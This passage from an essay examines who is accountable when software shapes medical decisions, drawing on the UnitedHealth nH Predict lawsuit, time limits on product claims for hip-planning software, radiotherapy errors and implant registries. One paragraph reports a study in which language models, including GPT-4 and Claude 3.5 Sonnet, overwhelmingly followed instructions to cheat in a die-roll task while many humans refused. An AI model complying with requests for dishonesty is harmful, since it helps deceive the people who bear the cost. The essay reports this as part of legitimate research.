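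The order of 9 March 2026 gives the families much of the evidence they need to find out who decided. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what benefits the company expected from it and whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgement. It must also produce the records of its internal AI review board and the performance evaluations of staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. Some of this material goes back to 2017, so that the families can compare practice before and after UnitedHealth began using the program. According to the order, a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the program and the company behind it.

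UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, data or medical guidelines the program relies on, because the court did not consider them relevant to the contracts. The families may therefore learn how staff used the predictions without being able to test how good those predictions were. The order did not decide whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) from May set about 6 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. That date may slip, since the court extended one deadline in September and asked both sides to propose changes to others, according to a later entry from the District of Minnesota.

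Federal and state rules limit how insurers may use software to refuse coverage. Medicare requires a physician or another suitable professional to review a private plan's refusal on medical grounds, and the plan must consider the individual patient's condition. The plan may not end care just because an algorithm predicted that the patient would have recovered by then. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed professional to make such decisions, and an Arizona law that took effect in 2026 requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually.

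These rules give a medical board someone to question, as in *Murphy*, but a doctor can sign off on a denial with little review, just as a surgeon can with a hip plan. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A regulator that wants real review should ask insurers how long their doctors spend on each claim and how often they overrule the software.

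### Claims that expire before the implant fails

Legal claims have time limits so that people do not have to defend themselves after witnesses have died and records have been lost. Hip implants can outlast those limits. Evans and colleagues (2019) estimated in *How long does a hip replacement last?* that about 89% of hip replacements last 15 years, 70% last 20 and 58% last 25. On those figures, about three-quarters of the failures in the first 25 years happen after year 15. Most of these later failures are probably due to ordinary wear, but a badly angled cup can also take years to loosen.

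The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets two time limits on claims. A patient must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation also ends ten years after the product went on the market or into service, unless she has already sued. If the injury appeared too slowly for her to sue within those ten years, the limit is 25 years instead.

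For planning software, the ten years start when the software goes into service, not when the patient has surgery. Suppose a hospital installs a planner in 2027 and uses the same version for a patient's hip replacement in 2033. The cup of her implant comes loose in 2038, five years after surgery but 11 years after the software went into service. She could probably use the 25-year limit if bone had been wearing away unnoticed around the implant, but that would be harder if the hip had been sound until it suddenly dislocated in 2038. A substantial modification to the software would restart the ten years, so her rights could depend on an update that neither she nor her surgeon knew about.

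Time limits can determine whom a patient can sue. In England, a patient generally has three years from learning of the injury to sue the hospital for negligence, with no final cut-off, while a product claim against the maker ends after ten years. In Texas, a patient must usually sue a doctor or hospital for negligence within two years of the treatment, but a claim against a product's maker can remain possible for up to 15 years after the sale. If a hip implant's cup fails after 12 years, the English patient may be able to sue only the hospital, and the Texan only the developer, regardless of who was at fault.

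### How distance affects judgement

Two studies suggest that people choose differently when they are further from the result. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, tested software that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer at a Toronto hospital. Doctors compared an AI plan with a human one for each patient, without being told which was which. They did this first in a simulation with 50 past patients, then for 50 new patients who would receive the plan they chose.

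Overall, the doctors considered 89% of the AI plans acceptable and preferred 72% of them to the human plans. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* reports that the median planning time fell from 118 hours to 47. According to Hospital Healthcare, the doctors chose 83% of the AI plans in the simulation but 61% when their choice determined a real patient's treatment (p = 0.02).

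With about 50 patients in each phase, the true fall could be between roughly 5 and 40 percentage points. The plans were unlabelled, so simple distrust of AI does not fully explain the fall, though experienced doctors may have recognised the software's style. The new patients may also have differed from the old ones. McIntosh and colleagues could not fully account for the fall, and they did not show that patients did better with either kind of plan. Even so, a hospital should not assume that surgeons who approve an AI plan for a stored scan would approve it for a patient they are about to operate on. This is another reason to hide faulty test plans among real cases instead of testing surgeons separately.

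Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied another kind of distance, between the person who wants a result and the act that produces it. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a machine by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

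| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---:|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were similar. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat.

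A third experiment indicates that vagueness matters more than the use of a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for more of it than they asked people. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to obey, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

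The sums were tiny and no patient was involved, so these percentages can't be applied to insurers or hospitals. But the set-up resembles a real choice, since a manager who would never write "stop paying for this woman's care although she cannot walk" might readily set a program's target to shorter stays. The results also suggest that involving more people in a decision can be a safeguard, because each of them can refuse, even though it makes it harder to say who is responsible. An insurer loses that safeguard when it replaces employees who might have objected with software.

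### Errors that take years to show

Distance also delays the news that something has gone wrong. Suppose hospitals use a planner for *v* operations a year, a fault harms a share *r* of the patients, and the harm takes *d* years to appear. By the time the first failures show, the number of patients who already have the fault built into their hips is about

$$H = r \times v \times d$$

A fault that harms 2% of patients, in software used for 5,000 operations a year, will have affected about 25 people if the problem appears after three months and 800 if it appears after eight years. After eight years, the developer will probably have replaced the software several times, so the discovery may be of little use in judging the current version.

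Slow harms are also easier to mistake for something else. In Panama, the overdoses caused symptoms severe enough that staff found the error within about seven months. At a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent in England, a misunderstanding about a planning system gave 1,045 patients too little radiation. Borrás reports that this went on from 1982 to 1990. Too little radiation causes no burns but lets the cancer come back, which also happens to some patients after correct treatment. Of the 1,045 patients, 492 had a local recurrence.

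The Panama investigation uncovered another slow problem by accident. When doctors reviewed 125 patients who had not received an overdose, they found that cervical cancer had returned more often than expected. The hospital had too few shielded rooms, so it had often delayed or omitted part of these patients' treatment, which may be one reason for the recurrences. Borrás points out that radiation regulators investigate overdoses, not recurrences. An institution can miss a large harm for years because nobody is responsible for tracking it.

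Insurers can have even less feedback, because they learn of a wrong refusal mainly when someone appeals. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, 1,000 refusals would lead to about two appeals, so the insurer would record at most about two mistakes, even if many of the other refusals were wrong. To find out how many were, it would have to follow up a random sample of patients who did not appeal.

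### Which remedies would help

Requiring a named person for each decision helps when that person had real control over it. Arizona's board could question Murphy because he had personally refused to approve the operation. By contrast, UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of employees had been involved in decisions to end coverage, and the judge limited the required names to those involved in 300 patients' cases.

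But names also made it easy to punish Panama's physicists, while the managers who had accepted the workload faced no charges. One signature is therefore not enough for AI hip planning. The developer should name who approved the software version, the hospital should name who set the time for review, and the surgeon should sign the plan. Each person would answer only for a choice they made, so philosophers would not first have to settle whether a responsibility gap exists.

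The die-roll experiments also suggest requiring organisations to write explicit rules for their software instead of setting a general goal. People were honest far more often when they had to spell out what the machine should do. A court could also examine an insurer's written rule more easily than a setting on a dial.

Borrás and a colleague used treatment charts to recalculate the dose of the first patient who died, and found that he had received 94 grays of radiation instead of the prescribed 40. There was no written note of the new method. Such a note would have prevented his death, because a colleague or an auditor could have tested the method.

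For hip planning, the harder question is how long to keep the scan, the plan and the record of the software version. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is far too short for an implant that may fail after 15 years. The Medical Device Regulation requires developers to keep technical documents for at least ten years after they sell the last device, or 15 years for implants, but a planning program counts as an ordinary device, so the ten-year minimum applies. Keeping the records for at least 25 years would be sensible, because that is the longest period in which a patient could bring a product claim. Someone must also keep a working copy of the old software so that the plan can be rerun.

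An implant registry records which implant each patient received and whether it later needed replacing. Its main advantage is the number of patients it covers. Suppose 3% of hips normally need a repeat operation within some period, and a faulty planner raises this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 5,300 patients planned with the faulty software and as many without it. A hospital that replaces 500 hips a year would take more than ten years to treat enough patients, but a country where surgeons use the planner 10,000 times a year would take about six months. In either case, researchers would still have to wait for the failures to occur.

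Registries have exposed bad implants before. In August 2010, DePuy recalled its ASR hip implant after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that about one in eight needed replacing within five years. But Australia's registry had already found a high failure rate in 2007, so a warning does not guarantee a quick response. A registry also cannot detect a planning fault unless it records the planning software and its version. Adding these would cost little. Researchers would still need to account for differences between hospitals, for example by comparing each hospital's results before and after it adopted the planner.

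The EU's 25-year limit on claims for injuries that are slow to appear is an improvement, but extra time does little to help a patient who cannot show what the software proposed. It also deters developers less than its length suggests. At an interest rate of 5%, a company can cover a $100,000 claim due in 20 years by setting aside about $38,000 today, and managers who expect to have left by then may set aside nothing.

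The company may not exist by then either. Multidata closed about 15 years after the accident in Panama, within the lifetime of most hip implants. Surgeons face a similar problem when they retire, and many buy "tail" insurance, which covers claims made after their ordinary policy ends. A law that gives patients 25 years to sue should require developers to buy the same kind of cover before they sell their software.
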